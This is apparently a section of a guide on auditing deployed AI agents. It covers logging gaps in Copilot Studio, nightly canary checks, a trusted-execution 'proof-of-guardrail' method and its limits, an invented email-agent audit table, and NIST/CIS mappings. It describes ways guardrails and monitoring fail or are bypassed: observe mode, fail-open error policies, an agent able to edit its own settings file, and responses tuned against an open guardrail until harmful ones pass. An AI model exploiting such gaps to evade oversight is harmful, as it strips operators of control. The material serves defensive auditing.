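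A vendor's own log may also have gaps. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Copilot Studio did not log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication for at least four weeks in August and September 2025. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October. In March 2026, Datadog reported that two of these four kinds of change were again sometimes missing from the log.

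These gaps matter for alerts that depend on the log. Datadog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio agent authentication modified* describes a rule that detects when somebody changes an agent so that users no longer have to sign in. Such a rule can react within minutes, but only if the log records the change. A daily export of the authentication setting would reveal the change even without a log entry.

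### Repeating the audit after a change

Changes to an agent's setup include edited settings, upgrades, new models or tools, and a new network address. The vendor can also change a hosted service without any action by the operator. In 2026 Microsoft announced that existing Agent 365 rules set to "Block" would stop blocking on 1 July until an administrator redefined them in a new place. It also told customers to move their saved queries to a new table. A company that audited its agents in June and ignored the announcement could have lost both the blocking and its ability to detect that the blocking had stopped.

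A full audit after every small edit would take too long, but the quick checks can run automatically. Every night, the harness can export its settings, compare their hash with the approved one and send the canaries. If a protection fails at a random time, a daily canary detects it after half a day on average, and a quarterly audit after about 45 days. A person can do the fault and limit tests after upgrades and larger changes.

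### Proving that a guardrail ran

All the live tests require access to the agent. Someone who uses another company's agent over the internet usually has to trust its developer's claim that a guardrail is in place. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check that claim without seeing the developer's private prompts.

Their method uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It works in four steps:

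1. The developer loads an open-source program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The environment records a hash of this program.
2. The program loads the private agent and passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For each response, the environment signs a document that contains the program's hash and a second hash, calculated from the user's message and the response.
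4. The user calculates both hashes independently and checks them and the signature.

The first hash no longer matches if the developer alters the guardrail, and the second no longer matches if the developer alters the response. In tests, the checks detected all 10 runs with modified guardrail code, all 100 with a damaged document and all 100 with a changed response.

In tests with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud, the method added 34% to the response time on average, with individual measurements between 25% and 38%. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second. The method also required a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist but hardly to a bank.

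A valid proof shows only that the guardrail ran, and the guardrail can still judge wrongly. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content. Because the guardrail has to be open source, a dishonest developer can also test responses against it until harmful ones pass.

Configuration is another weakness. The proof covers the guardrail's settings as well as its code, but it doesn't show that the settings are safe. A guardrail that runs in observe mode or fails open during an outage would still produce a valid proof, so users have to read the published settings or rely on somebody who has. Users would also have to trust the outside service that ran Llama Guard in the experiment.

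The method is therefore most useful to someone who buys or uses an agent that another company runs. The retailer controls its own harness, so it would learn more from a canary test, at almost no cost.

### Auditing the email agent

The table applies the live tests to the six settings of the invented email agent. The results are invented too.

| Setting | Test | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
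| Guardrail mode: observe | Request an email to the forbidden test mailbox | The email arrives, and the log records a violation | Change the mode to block |
| Error policy: allow | Stop the guardrail and request a reply | The harness sends the reply unchecked | Set a policy for each kind of action |
| Check timeout: 5 seconds | Time 1,000 ordinary checks | 30 take longer than 5 seconds | Raise it to 10 seconds |
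| Iteration limit: 50 turns | Give the agent a task that cannot finish | The run stops after 50 turns, although the longest normal run took nine | Lower it to 15 |
| Message content in logs: off | Look up who received a test email | The log shows an email but no recipient | Log recipients as codes, and keep full text in restricted storage |
| Settings file: writable by the agent | Edit a test value from the agent's account | The edit succeeds | Give the file to another account |

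The retailer should repair the settings file first, because the agent could otherwise undo every other repair. The retailer should then correct the guardrail mode and repeat the test of the error policy. While the guardrail is in observe mode, the harness sends every reply whether or not the check finishes, so the test can't show whether the error policy works.

Comparing the exported settings with a baseline would reveal four of the six problems if the baseline had the right values. The timeout might match the baseline and still be too short, which an auditor can detect only with the measurement. The settings file does not list its own access rights, so an auditor who reads only the export would miss the problem with them, which can bring back all the others.

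### Official guidance

Two general standards already cover most of the procedure, although neither was designed for agents. One is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, whose fifth revision is final. The other is version 8.1 of the CIS Controls, which the non-profit Center for Internet Security published in 2024.

| Part of the audit | NIST SP 800-53 | CIS Controls |
|---|---|---|
| List the agents | CM-8, component inventory | 1 and 2, inventories of devices and software |
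| Export and compare settings | CM-2, baseline configuration; CM-6, configuration settings | 4, secure configuration |
| Test the protections | SI-6, verification of security functions | 18, penetration testing |
| Match the logs | AU-6, review of audit records | 8, audit log management |
| Repeat after changes | CM-3, change control; CM-4, impact analysis | 4, secure configuration |

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list covers risks such as tool misuse and the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. It can help an auditor choose canary tests, but it does not prescribe values for settings.

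NIST has also begun work on more specific guidance. In an August 2025 concept paper, it proposed versions of its SP 800-53 controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. Neither document is final, so an auditor can borrow ideas from them but should not report a departure from them as a failure to meet a standard.
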